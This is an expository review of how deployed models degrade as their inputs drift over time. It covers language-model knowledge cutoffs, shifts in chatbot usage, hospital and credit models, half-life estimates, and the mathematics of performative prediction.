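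In *Mind the Gap*, Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of models on equal amounts of text. The training text for one model in each pair ended in September 2017, while the other's included documents from 2018 and 2019. They then tested how well both models predicted the same new documents from those two years.

| Text | Perplexity of up-to-date model | Perplexity of outdated model | Increase |
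|---|---|---|---|
| News, smaller collection | 21.11 | 22.45 | 6% |
| News, larger collection | 18.38 | 21.33 | 16% |
| Scientific abstracts | 21.38 | 23.07 | 8% |

The up-to-date model had a bigger advantage in the larger collection, where about 35% of its training text came from 2018 and 2019, compared with 6% in the smaller one. The 16% therefore doesn't show that news changed faster in the larger collection.

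The gap widened over the two test years. A model with 60% more parameters had a lower perplexity overall but went out of date just as fast, and by the end of 2019 it was doing worse than the smaller, up-to-date model. Predictions of names and numbers got worse fastest, and politics and sport changed faster than lifestyle topics. Lazaridou and colleagues identified 287 words that became common only after the training period, such as "Novichok", the nerve agent used in a 2018 poisoning in England. The outdated model's perplexity on these words was 110, about five times its overall figure.

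Perplexity doesn't show how much performance on a practical task will drop. In *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment* (2021), Luu, Khashabi and colleagues trained GPT-2 to do eight tasks, using labeled examples from one period at a time, and tested it on other periods. They scored most tasks by F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. Over five years, scores fell by between about 1 point, for guessing a restaurant review's star rating, and about 40, for guessing whether a US politician's tweet came from a Democrat or a Republican.

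The raw fall in score can mislead, as it does for the politicians' tweets. A model trained on 2015 tweets scored 91.4 on tweets from 2015 and 48.4 on tweets from 2020, about what guessing would achieve. But a model trained on 2020 tweets scored only 78.0 on the 2020 test, so about 13 points of the 43-point fall came from a harder test and the other 30 from the model's age. Some of the drift was label shift, since Republican tweets outnumbered Democratic ones by more than two to one in 2015 and the reverse was true by 2020. The rate of decline also depends on the task, not just the kind of text. When the task was to classify names in tweets as people, places or organizations, the loss averaged only about 1 point per year.

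### Temporal tests since 2025

More recent tests cover longer periods and larger models. In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) used 114 releases of Common Crawl from May 2013 to July 2024. This public archive of web pages supplies much of the training text for language models. The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter model on the first release and updated it on each later one in turn. They tested the successive versions on text from other months and compared them with a model trained on the whole period. The table gives results for one of their simpler updating methods, which used only the newest data at each step.

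| Text | Perplexity relative to full-period model: text from about the same time as the latest update | Text from later months |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages in general | −1% | +16% |
| News sites | 0% | +10% |
| Wikipedia pages | +2% | +6% |
| Stack Overflow (programming questions) | +5% | +15% |
| Documentation for PyTorch | 0% | +19% |
| Documentation for NumPy | +7% | +7% |
| Mathematics questions | +3% | +1% |

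If the tests were evenly spaced, the average gap between the latest update and the later web text was nearly four years. The model was much worse at predicting later documentation for PyTorch, a software library from 2016, but the date made no difference for NumPy, a library from 1995. The model also did no worse on later mathematics questions. Li and colleagues found that the oldest web data, from before 2016, was the most useful for mathematics.

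Some of the drift in web text comes from how the archive collects pages. In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) examined three training collections built from Common Crawl, covering up to 13 years. Average document length, grammar, subject matter and meaning all moved steadily away from their 2013 values. The sharpest change in subject matter came in 2017, when Common Crawl widened its coverage and the number of websites in the collections doubled or tripled, a change that would not have appeared in what users typed to a chatbot.

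Thomas and colleagues then trained a separate small model on each year's text and tested it on every other year. Performance declined smoothly as the gap between training and test years grew, and it declined faster when the test text was newer than the training text than when it was older. This makes sense because text can mention people and events from earlier years but not from later ones. Deployed models always face the harder case, since they are used after their training text was written.

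Results for large current models are more mixed. Thomas and colleagues tested two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, without web access, on questions about news articles from 2007 to 2020 and on identifying the papers cited in scientific passages from 2012 to 2025. The models did better on news questions from later years but worse on citations from later years. Their news scores varied with the date of the articles even though all the articles were years old when OpenAI released the models in 2026.

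Thomas and colleagues also ran 19 versions of open-weight models on 12 datasets with dates. Predicting each year's score from the previous year's gave an average error of 2.0 percentage points, compared with 3.1 points when predicting from the average of all earlier years, so most scores moved slowly. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems that grows over time, a score from one month earlier was off by about 8 points and a score from twelve months earlier by about 19. There were only about 44 problems a month, so chance could explain most of the one-month error but not the increase over longer gaps. Recent months still predicted scores better than older ones when Thomas and colleagues used only problems from after each model's training, so memorized answers can't be the whole explanation. The problems may have changed in difficulty.

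### Knowledge cutoffs

A model's knowledge cutoff is the date on which its training data end. AWS's *GPT-6 Astra* gives a cutoff of April 30, 2026 for that OpenAI model, which AWS, Amazon's cloud business, began to offer on September 8. AWS will not withdraw it before September 8, 2027, when its knowledge will be more than 16 months old. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists a cutoff of June 2026 and a retirement date no earlier than September 1, 2027. The relevant gap between training data and use is thus often shorter for commercial models than in the research above, although customers may keep using a model for longer.

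A model's stated training cutoff can be a poor guide to what it knows. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) asked models 1,713 questions about events from 2021 to 2025 whose details nobody could have predicted. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 2, and an algorithm looked for dates at which the average score dropped. xAI's Grok-4 averaged about 1.7 on events up to late 2024, which matched its declared cutoff of November 2024. But when asked for its cutoff, it answered November 2023.

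The average score of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 dropped twice, from 1.25 on events up to February 2023 to 0.93 on events from then to December 2024, and then to 0.05 on later events. Its knowledge had therefore thinned out almost two years before its declared cutoff of January 2025. Some of the first drop may reflect more refusals rather than missing knowledge, because the model declined to answer 29% of the questions in the first period and 47% in the second, and a refusal lowers the score. The score of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B dropped for events from September 2023 onward, before its declared cutoff in mid-2024. It averaged 0.19 on these later questions but declined only 32% of them, so it often gave wrong answers instead of declining.

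One would expect a gradual decline because people keep writing about an event for years, so a training collection that ends in 2025 contains much more about 2020 than about 2024. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) gives this explanation for its results on medical guidelines. Models' accuracy on current recommendations fell in a roughly straight line as the guidelines got newer, with no sudden drop at the training cutoff. A topic can therefore lie inside the support of the training distribution and still be so rare there that the model performs poorly on it.

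A model can score lower on material from after its training cutoff both because the material has drifted and because the model had memorized some of the earlier material. *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs* (2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on repairing crashes in an operating system's kernel, the program at its core. The model's rate of successful repairs was 6.85% higher on bugs from before its January 2025 cutoff than on later ones, and the rate at which its repairs closely matched the developers' own was 22.73% higher. The larger gap in matching suggests that the model had memorized some of the published fixes. The bugs had also changed, with 15% of the later ones in parts of the kernel that didn't appear among the earlier ones.

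Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, prove a general limit on tests that ask models to "forecast" events that have already happened. Scores alone can't show whether a model does better on events before its training cutoff because it saw the answers or because it knows more about that period overall. In five leading models that scored higher before the cutoff, they found no significant sign that the models had seen the answers.

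Models do worse at some tasks because they treat anything unfamiliar as false. *HALLMARK* (2026) asked models to detect invented references in scientific papers. Several wrongly flagged at least 59% of the genuine references from 2024 and 2025, but two others were about as accurate on these as on references from 2021 to 2023. Those two had also finished training by mid-2025, so an early cutoff doesn't make this error inevitable. In the same tests, results for two Anthropic models changed between May and September 2026 although the models' names and the test settings stayed the same, so outsiders can't assume that a commercial model is frozen.

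More capable models do not necessarily go out of date more slowly. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) reviews work by Zhu and colleagues in which newer models did better overall but often declined faster on material from after their release. Training on more recent text does help a little, even with events that happened after the text was written. In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026), six small models were trained further on newer web pages and then answered questions about events later than any of those pages. Their average F1, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by 0.028 from about 0.49, and five of the six improved.

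### What web search supplies

Many deployed models can now search the web. The model writes a query, and software runs the search and adds passages from the results to the prompt. The model then answers with current text in its prompt, although its parameters have not changed.

Lazaridou and colleagues' results show why this works. When one of the 287 new words first appeared in a document, the outdated model's perplexity was 695. When the word appeared again, perplexity fell to 76 if the first occurrence was still within the span of text the model could process, because the model could copy it. Otherwise, perplexity was above 2,700. In another test, one model was trained on news up to the end of 2008 and another on news up to the end of 2009. Both scored an F1 of 0.47 out of 1 on questions about 2009 news when they were given articles containing the answers.

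Search helps only if the model uses it, and a question may not indicate that its answer has changed. Pęzik and colleagues asked Meta's Llama 3.1, without search, whether action was needed at a certain level of lead in factory workers' blood. The European Union had adopted that level as its limit in February 2024, after the model's training data ended. The model relied on older, less protective American limits, and its answer expressed no doubt that they were current. A model with a search tool could make the same mistake if it answered without searching.

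Search can also return old pages. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) compared models' answers to yes-or-no questions with and without an outdated passage in the prompt. With the passage, models often switched to the old answer even when they had learned the newer one in training.

A model given current text also does not necessarily learn how to do a task whose right answers have changed. Luu and colleagues gave GPT-2 extra training on unlabeled tweets from 2020, then trained it on labeled examples from 2015 to identify politicians' parties. The extra training raised its score on 2020 tweets only from 48.4 to 50.8, while training on labeled examples from 2020 raised it to 78.0. The experiment updated the model's parameters, which search does not do, but it suggests that knowing the new vocabulary is a small part of the problem when the link between words and parties has changed.

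### Changes in what people ask for

Drift in tasks is harder to study because only the companies that run the models can see most of the conversations. According to *How People Use ChatGPT*, Thoughtful Technologist's summary of a large 2025 working paper by OpenAI researchers and academic colleagues, the share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% in 2024 to 73% in 2025. If messages are divided only into work and non-work, the total variation distance between the two years is 0.20. By mid-2025 more than 700 million people were using ChatGPT every week, so some of the change could reflect who was using it as well as what each person wanted. In either case, a frozen model receives the same changed mix of inputs.

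Anthropic (2026) compared the use of its Claude models from February 5 to 12, 2026 with data from November 2025. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time* reports that the ten most common tasks made up 24% of traffic on Claude.ai in November and 19% in February. November's top ten tasks can't have made up more than 19% of traffic in February, because no ten tasks did. The total variation distance between the November and February distributions of traffic was therefore at least 0.05. Personal use rose from 35% to 42% of conversations over the same period, which raises the lower bound to 0.07.

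Multiplying these figures by four would give a yearly distance of 0.20 to 0.28, close to the figure for ChatGPT, but this assumes that use keeps moving in the same direction. Coursework, for example, follows the school year, so comparing one February with the next might show less change than comparing November with February. The direct estimate of 0.20 for ChatGPT is better evidence of a year's movement, although it covers only one product during a period of rapid growth.

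Each of these distances is only a lower limit, because broad categories can hide changes. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* divides ChatGPT's messages another way. People ask the model to carry out a task, such as drafting a letter, in 40% of all messages and 56% of work messages. If the 40% applies to 2025 and the shares within work and non-work messages were the same a year earlier, the overall share would have been about 44% in 2024. Counting only these requests would then give a distance of 0.04 between the two years, a fifth of the distance found by dividing the same messages into work and non-work use.

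Finer categories would reveal more, provided the sorting method stays the same. If a company changes the software that assigns conversations to categories, each category's share can change even when people's requests do not. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) introduced a new classifier and a higher sampling rate, so differences from the February figures could reflect the new methods rather than a change in use.

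A list of subjects can also miss a change in how people work. Coding was still the most common use on Claude.ai in February 2026, at 35%, but The Decoder notes that it was moving to Anthropic's interface for developers, where the coding agent Claude Code made up a growing share. If coding stayed at 35% of all use while agents went from doing one-fifth of it to four-fifths, a count by subject would show no change. Counting agents and chat separately would give a distance of at least 0.21.

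### Longer inputs, agents and AI-written text

An agent is a model that works in steps, using tools to search, open files or run programs. Each time it uses a tool, software adds the result and the model's own earlier output to the model's input, so the person's request may be a small part of the total. A 100-word request is less than 1% of a prompt of 20,000 tokens (the words and pieces of words that models process).

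Prompts of this length are common in programming. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) studied 100 trillion tokens of use on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to models from many companies. According to a summary of the study by Empirical Economics of AI, the average programming prompt is more than 20,000 tokens long, and programming is the main source of growth in prompt length. The first widely used reasoning model was released in December 2024, and by late 2025 reasoning models accounted for more than half of all use. These models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and those steps become part of the text on which the answer depends.

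OpenRouter's customers are not typical of AI users. Roleplay, for example, accounted for about half of the tokens they used with open-weight models. But current models can take in very long inputs. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the model's limit as 1,050,000 tokens, whereas Li and colleagues and Thomas and colleagues trained their test models on stretches of 2,048 tokens. Their results show how models handle new words and subjects in short passages, but not whether a model trained mostly on short documents can follow an agent's long record of files and error messages.

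More of the text that reaches models also comes from other models. Thomas and colleagues ran a detector of AI-written text on two of their web collections. Its estimates were flat until OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and then rose sharply. Four phrases typical of chatbots, including "rich tapestry", followed the same pattern. The rise is unlikely to be just detector error, because the estimates were flat for so long before ChatGPT, though people may have picked up some of the phrases themselves. The other trends in the collections began years earlier, so AI-written text can't be their only cause.

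This evidence covers web pages, which models process in training and when they search, not what people type or paste into a chatbot. It also doesn't show that AI-written text makes inputs drift faster. *Temporal Flattening in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) compared people's writing over several years with text that models generated to match each person. The models' word choice changed more from year to year than the people's, but the meaning of the models' text changed less. On measures of thought and emotion, the writing of 76% to 97% of the people, depending on the model, changed more than the text generated to match it. As AI-written text spreads, a monitor that counts words could therefore show faster drift while one that compares meanings shows slower drift.

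## How fast inputs leave the training distribution

Calculating a rate of drift requires a starting point, an elapsed time and a measure that means the same thing at the start and the end. Few of the figures reported so far have all three. The table gives some of the best-documented cases, with a dash where there is no comparable figure.

| Field | Source | Reference period | Time elapsed | Change in inputs | Loss |
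|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine: System A | Kopanitsa | Validation before deployment | Up to 18–24 months | More missing and late data | AUROC from 0.82 to 0.78; calibration slope from 1.01 to 0.71 |
| Credit: Lending Club | Solozobov | 2008 | 10 years | PSI of 1.96 for features, 0.76 for scores | — |
| Credit: Lending Club | Shoeibi and colleagues | 2013 | 3 years | — | AUROC 0.008–0.016 below retrained models; predicted risk off by 7–8 points |
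| Search: Twitter queries | Lin and Mishne | Each day in October 2011 | 1 day | 32% of the top 1,000 replaced | — |
| Search: ranking by past clicks | Cancellieri and colleagues | March 2023 | 5 months | — | Lead over BM25 halved |
| Language: news | Lazaridou and colleagues | Up to September 2017 | 3–27 months | 287 newly common words | Perplexity 16% above an up-to-date model |
| Language: ChatGPT messages | OpenAI researchers | 2024 | 1 year | Total variation distance of at least 0.20 | — |

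Most of these rows can't be compared. The PSI has no upper limit, total variation distance never exceeds 1, and turnover among popular queries excludes rare ones, so we can't tell from the table whether credit applications drifted faster than searches. The losses also have different units and baselines. Kopanitsa compared a model with its own earlier results, while Shoeibi and colleagues compared old models with new ones on the same loans.

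Even within one field, the choice of reference period can change how far inputs appear to have moved. *CredWise* (2026), which describes a credit-risk system, compares Lending Club's 2018 loans with all those from 2007 to 2016. Only one of the 12 features it lists has a PSI above 0.25. That feature is the share of available credit that borrowers were using, with a PSI of 0.33. The PSI for income is 0.01. Solozobov's figure for 2018 is much higher, at 1.96, mainly because it compares that year with 2008, although the two lists of features also differ. By Solozobov's counts, about 80% of the loans made from 2008 to 2016 date from 2014 or later, so the *CredWise* reference period is in effect 2014 to 2016.

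### A half-life for one hospital model

System A allows a rough calculation. The advantage of its AUROC over guessing was 0.32 at validation and averaged 0.28 after the first six months of use. If the follow-up lasted 24 months, this later period is centered about 15 months after deployment. Suppose that the advantage decays exponentially, losing the same proportion every month. The time it takes to halve is then

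half-life = 15 × ln 2 / ln(0.32/0.28) ≈ 78 months,

or about six and a half years.

The estimated half-life is uncertain. It is about five years if the follow-up lasted only 18 months, or if the advantage declined in a straight line over 24 months. Sampling error matters more, since using the ends of the confidence intervals for the two AUROCs gives half-lives from under 4 years to about 26. The same calculation gives half-lives of about 4 years for System D, just under 5 for System B and 14 for System C.

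Calibration slipped within months, so the hospital had less time than a half-life of six and a half years might suggest. Kopanitsa found that in the first three months of use, the average calibration slope of the four systems was already 0.08 below its validation value, well outside the margin of error. The average AUROC had fallen by only 0.01, which could have been chance.

Calibration did not worsen at a constant rate either. System A's calibration slope fell by 0.13 in the first six months, a period centered on month 3. If it had kept falling exponentially at that rate, it would have been about 0.5 by month 15, but it was 0.71.

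### Why inputs, calibration and ranking change at different speeds

Suppose a patient's log-odds of deteriorating are a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, where x₁ is breathing rate and x₂ is age, and a model has learned this formula exactly. If the ward starts admitting older patients, the inputs change but the formula stays right. If doctors start transferring all patients sooner, a rises and the model understates every risk, but it still ranks patients correctly. The ranking becomes wrong only if b₁ and b₂ change relative to each other, for example because age starts to matter more and breathing rate less.

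Any change in the patients can therefore count as input drift, but only some changes worsen ranking. This is why inputs often drift first and ranking worsens last, though System D was an exception.

Decisions can change at yet another speed, because they depend on how many cases cross a threshold. At the German community hospital, Cabanillas Silva and colleagues found that unnecessary alerts increased for all three conditions, while the rate of missed cases stayed stable. *From Network Experience to Subscriber Retention* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a model that predicts which customers will leave a mobile operator. The model met its targets for up to five months, but the share of flagged customers who left had already fallen sharply in the second test window, and neither the PSI nor the amount of missing data explained the drop. The share of departing customers it flagged hardly changed.

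### Gradual and sudden drift

Kopanitsa describes the decline of the four hospital systems as gradual. In other cases, most of the decline happened at once. The emergency triage model in *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* got worse mainly during the pandemic. Its average AUROC was still above its training AUROC, so a half-life calculated from that average would show no decay. Vanderbilt's suicide-risk model changed abruptly when the hospital widened its use.

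A constant rate is misleading when performance declines both gradually and suddenly. Suppose a model's AUROC falls by 0.001 a month, and a change in hospital practice lowers it by another 0.05 once every three years. The total loss over three years is 0.086, or about 0.029 a year. But the model loses 0.012 in a year without a sudden change and 0.062 in a year with one, so the average is too high for two of the years and too low for the other.

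Separate estimates of the slow decline and the frequency of sudden changes would be more useful. The frequency is hard to estimate from one system. If sudden changes happen at random, once every three years on average, about half of two-year studies will include none.

### Vela and colleagues: 128 combinations of model and data

*Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (2022) is the best-known attempt to measure how models age across industries. Vela, Sharp and colleagues tested four common kinds of model on each of 32 datasets, for a total of 128 model-dataset pairs. The four were a penalized linear regression, a random forest, gradient-boosted trees and a neural network. They predicted flight delays at 15 US airports, the next day's price of 11 stocks, waiting times at four outpatient clinics, and the next day's temperature and humidity in Basel.

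The researchers simulated 20,000 deployments. In each one, they picked a random date, trained a model on the year before it, and tested the model on data from a random number of days later. They divided the model's mean squared error on the later data by its error at the time of training, so a ratio of 2 means the error had doubled. For each pair, they plotted the median, 25th percentile, and 75th percentile of this ratio against the model's age.

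The article reports "temporal model degradation" in 91% of the 128 pairs but doesn't define how large an increase in error counted as degradation. It uses an explicit threshold, a doubling of the error, only in a separate analysis of two datasets. The 91% may therefore include small increases as well as severe ones.

Some models' errors rose slowly, while others stayed low for a long time and then rose sharply. On the Basel weather data, a neural network was accurate for about a year before it deteriorated sharply, while a linear regression stayed accurate for several years. In some cases, the typical error grew little but the gap between good and bad results widened. Errors in predicting flight delays and clinic waits rose and fell over a 365-day cycle, even though the original data had no visible seasonal pattern. Seasonal swings in error were stronger for a neural network trained on three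 months of weather data than for one trained on a full year.

The expected error of a frozen model can't change if the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes stays the same, because the model always gives the same answer to the same input. Vela and colleagues conclude that aging is a separate phenomenon that drift in the data can trigger but not fully explain, which is true if "drift" means only a visible trend in the data. Models differ in how sensitive they are to a given change. For instance, a random forest averages outcomes from its training data, so it can't predict a stock price higher than any it was trained on, even if the price has been rising steadily.

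The 91% is not a forecast for any one system. Airports and stocks account for 26 of the 32 datasets, and airports in one country share weather and airlines, so the 128 results are far from independent. Vela and colleagues also chose data without abrupt changes, which probably makes aging look milder than it is in practice. They kept only models that fitted well at first, which may make aging look worse, because some models that start with unusually good results will do less well later by chance alone. The figure also doesn't refer to a specific period of time, so even a lender or hospital with a similar model could not use it to decide when to retrain.

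### Holzinger and Colletti: accuracy and decay

Holzinger and Colletti tested many kinds of neural network with what they call a temporal drift matrix. Each row is a training cutoff and each column is a test period. For example, the cell in row 1950 and column 1970 shows how a model trained on everything up to 1950 performs on data from 1970. Cells on the diagonal show performance on held-out data from the last training period, and cells to the right of the diagonal show performance on later data. Decay is the average of the diagonal cells minus the average of all the later cells, with the subtraction reversed when the cells measure error.

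The data came from three collections. In the first, models identified the sex of American high-school students in 37,921 yearbook portraits from 1905 to 2013. In the second, they predicted star ratings from 300,000 Amazon reviews written between 2014 and 2023. In the third, they sorted abstracts posted on the preprint server arXiv between 2000 and 2025 into seven subjects. The average gaps in the table follow from the number of periods in each matrix.

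| Data and type of loss | Average gap | Convolutional (images) or recurrent (text) networks | Simplest networks | Frozen pretrained encoders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portraits: points of accuracy | About 35 years | 12.3–13.9 | 7.1–12.7 | 7.9–10.4 |
| Reviews: increase in squared error | About 3.5 years | 0.106–0.128 | 0.075–0.089 | 0.043–0.099 |
| Abstracts: AUROC × 100 | About 9 years | 2.9–3.2 | 2.7–3.4 | 2.5–7.3 |

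A pretrained encoder is a network, already trained on a large general collection of data, that turns an image or text into a list of numbers. Holzinger and Colletti left the encoders unchanged and trained only a small final layer for each task. On portraits and reviews, the networks that were most accurate in-distribution often lost accuracy fastest, while the frozen encoders usually lost it more slowly. The proposed explanation is that the accurate networks rely on details specific to the period of their training data, such as hairstyles, which change first.

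The abstracts were an exception. All the networks trained for the task started within about a point of each other and declined by similar amounts. Holzinger and Colletti suggest that the general text encoder underlying these networks already captured the topic, which left little period-specific detail to learn. Most of the frozen encoders behaved similarly, but DeBERTa-v3 lost 6.5 points and ELECTRA lost 7.3. DeBERTa-v3 had been the steadiest model on reviews, so an encoder that declines slowly on one task may decline quickly on another.

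Slower decay also doesn't make a model the better choice. The largest convolutional network still averaged 79% on later portraits after losing 13.7 points, while the best frozen encoder averaged 71%. Models that start near 50%, the score for guessing, have fewer points to lose. Measured as a share of their advantage over guessing, as for System A above, the convolutional networks lost about a third and the frozen encoders lost between 31% and 50%. By this measure, the encoders were not generally more durable.

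Results also varied widely between periods, which the averages do not show. Among models trained on portraits up to 1944, the frozen encoders lost 21.4 points on later years and the convolutional networks lost 16.7, the reverse of the overall pattern. With a cutoff of 1978, the convolutional networks did 5.3 points better on later portraits than on those from 1978. Holzinger and Colletti did not match the networks for size or test whether the differences were statistically significant, so the comparison between kinds of network is tentative.

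### Changing difficulty and the selection of cases

A model can't improve by aging, so the later portraits must have been easier to classify. Later data can also be harder, which makes a model seem to age faster than it does. Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle, in *Tracking Adaptation Time*, separate aging from changes in difficulty by dividing an old model's accuracy in each later period by that of a model trained on data from that period. In their yearbook tests, one method classified about 99% of portraits from around 1970 correctly but only 77% of later ones. It still kept about 90% of the retrained models' accuracy, which implies that those models averaged about 86%. Of the 22-point drop, roughly 13 points came from harder portraits and 9 from the model's age.

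This ratio has its own weakness, because guessing would achieve 58% of the retrained models' accuracy. How long a model lasts also depends on the accuracy limit chosen. On satellite images, Iovine and colleagues counted a model as stable while it kept at least 60% of a retrained model's accuracy, and six methods lasted between 1.7 and 5.1 years on average. A stricter limit would shorten those times, and the tests covered only six years.

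*Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026) also uses retrained models as the baseline, comparing older models for predicting suicide risk with ones trained in the same year as the test data. With the method it proposes, the older models' AUROCs were lower by an average of 2.6% over two years and 7.7% over eight. With a more conservative method, the average gap over eight years was only 5.2%, but mainly because its models were weaker to begin with.

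*Temporal Effects on Pre-trained Models for Language Processing Tasks* (2021) points out that a single later test period isn't enough to measure a rate. Lazaridou and colleagues trained 11 language models on equal amounts of text, moving the training period back six months each time, and tested them all on the same text from 2018 and 2019. They repeated their main comparison with other test years and found similar losses, so the result did not depend on two unusual years. Luu and colleagues combined many pairs of training and test years into one score per task by fitting a straight line to the losses. The slope is easy to compare between tasks, but it hides any sudden change.

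The choice of cases can bias a rate in either direction. Kopanitsa excluded retrained systems, which may have removed some of the fastest declines. But researchers may be more likely to study a model after it has visibly failed. *From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models*, a review of medical prediction, found that few studies followed models for more than 12 months, although worsening calibration over 12 to 36 months appeared common.

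To get a better estimate, researchers would follow a group of models chosen at deployment, including any their owners later withdrew. For each model, they would record changes in the inputs, calibration and ranking over the same periods, note the dates of software or policy changes, and train a new model in each period for comparison. None of the studies in the first table did all of this, so their figures can't show how much loss to expect from a given amount of input drift.

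## How a deployed system changes its own inputs

Most of the drift described so far had outside causes, such as a pandemic, a recession or a new laboratory test. But the data can also change because people act on a model's predictions. If a model predicts that a loan applicant is risky, the bank may charge a higher interest rate, which makes the loan harder to repay. The bank's records will then show more defaults among such applicants, even if nothing else has changed.

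Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave this kind of feedback a mathematical form. Instead of one fixed distribution, they use a distribution D(θ) that depends on θ, the parameters of the deployed model. Retraining then follows the rule

next θ = the parameters with the lowest average loss on D(current θ).

A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data produced under its own deployment returns the same model. Such a model is optimal for the distribution it causes, and after this retraining, its training and deployment distributions match exactly. The performative prediction framework assumes that the same model always produces the same distribution, so it leaves out drift from other causes.

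### When retraining converges

*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) uses the example of a route forecast, which can become wrong because drivers follow it. Suppose an app forecasts the delay on a main road, and drivers avoid the road when the forecast delay is long. On one such road, a forecast of m minutes leads to an actual delay of 30 − 0.5m minutes. On another, where drivers react more strongly, the actual delay is 50 − 1.5m minutes. Each time the app retrains, it forecasts the delay it has just observed.

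| Actual delay | First forecast | After one retraining | After two | After three | After four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 − 0.5m | 24 | 18 | 21 | 19.5 | 20.25 |
| 50 − 1.5m | 24 | 14 | 29 | 6.5 | 40.25 |

On both roads, a forecast of 20 minutes is stable because it causes a delay of 20 minutes. Retraining moves the forecast toward 20 minutes on the first road and away from it on the second. Since a delay can't be negative, the second forecast ends up alternating between 0 and 50 minutes. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) analyzes this kind of rule, in which the next prediction is a + b × the current one. Each retraining multiplies the distance from the stable prediction by b, so the predictions converge only if b is between −1 and 1.

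The general theorem of Perdomo and colleagues has the same structure. Retraining converges to a unique stable model if

ε < γ/β.

Here ε is the sensitivity, the most the distribution can move for each unit of change in the parameters. The strong convexity γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, so a high γ means the loss rises steeply away from the best parameters. The smoothness β limits how much the slope of the loss can change when the data or the parameters change. Each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. For the squared error of the delay forecast, γ and β are both 2, so this bound guarantees that the distance shrinks only if ε is below 1. It is 0.5 on the first road and 1.5 on the second.

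Even on the second road, the app could calculate the stable forecast. Hardt shows that two retrainings are enough to estimate how strongly people respond. The forecast fell by 10 minutes and then rose by 15, so b is 15/(−10), or −1.5. That makes a 50 and the stable forecast 50/2.5, or 20. This method works only if the response is linear and stays the same between retrainings.

### A stable model can be a bad one

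A match between training and deployment is therefore possible in principle, but it doesn't make a model good. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that offers ECMO, a machine that oxygenates the blood outside the body, only to patients whose predicted chance of survival is at least 10%. For patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant, the model predicts 9%, so they no longer receive ECMO, and they die. After retraining, the model predicts 0%. That prediction is accurate, and further retraining will not change it, even if better machines could save some of these patients.

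In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) construct a problem in which the only stable model is the worst one. In one version, a model has a single parameter θ between −1 and 1, and deploying it gives an average loss of −0.25θ². Each retraining multiplies θ by 0.75, so θ approaches 0, where the loss is highest. The convergence condition holds throughout. This is an extreme case, and Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models are close together when the loss is strongly curved and the model has little influence on the data.

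The model with the lowest loss may not be desirable either. Perdomo and colleagues describe a coin whose bias depends on the prediction. With one choice of numbers in their formulas, the stable model correctly predicts a 77% chance of heads. The model with the lowest squared error predicts 90%, but the coin then lands heads only 80% of the time. Its loss is lower because the exaggerated prediction makes the coin more biased and so easier to predict.

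### Alerts that prevent the predicted outcome

Balcarcel and colleagues also consider a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Doctors respond with fluids and steroids, the patient's blood pressure stays up, and the model appears to have overestimated the risk.

Retraining can make this worse. Suppose that patients with certain readings have a 40% risk without treatment and a 20% risk with it, and doctors treat everyone whose predicted risk is above 30%. A prediction of 40% leads to treatment, so the hospital observes a risk of 20%. A model retrained on this data predicts 20%, doctors stop treating these patients, and the risk returns to 40%. No prediction matches the risk it produces, because predictions above 30% lead to a risk of 20% and all others lead to a risk of 40%.

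*Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) points out that thresholds of this kind are common in medicine and education. Near such a threshold, a small change in a prediction can cause a large change in the outcome, which violates the 2020 convergence condition. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) proves that a random mixture of models can still be stable. In the sepsis example, the hospital could choose at random between predicting just over 30% and just under 30%. Half the patients would receive treatment, the average risk would be 30%, and no other prediction would fit the pooled data noticeably better. But the other half would miss a treatment that halves their risk.

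*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result for hospitals that previously treated either everyone or no one and now use a model to choose. If the model is well calibrated both before and after deployment, it has made no difference to patients' outcomes, because either nobody's treatment changed or it changed only for patients on whom the treatment has no effect. Worse calibration can be a sign that a model is helping, so some of the decline that Kopanitsa measured in hospitals could have come from successful treatment.

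AUROC can also mislead by rising when a model harms patients. In another hypothetical case from van Amsterdam and colleagues, a cancer center limits radiotherapy to patients with a good predicted chance of surviving six months. Patients with fast-growing tumors have worse prospects but benefit more from radiotherapy. Once they stop receiving it, more of them die early, and the model separates survivors from non-survivors better than before. A more reliable test would be to give the model to some doctors chosen at random and compare their patients' outcomes with those of the other doctors' patients. Balcarcel and colleagues also recommend such trials but warn that they are expensive and can take years.

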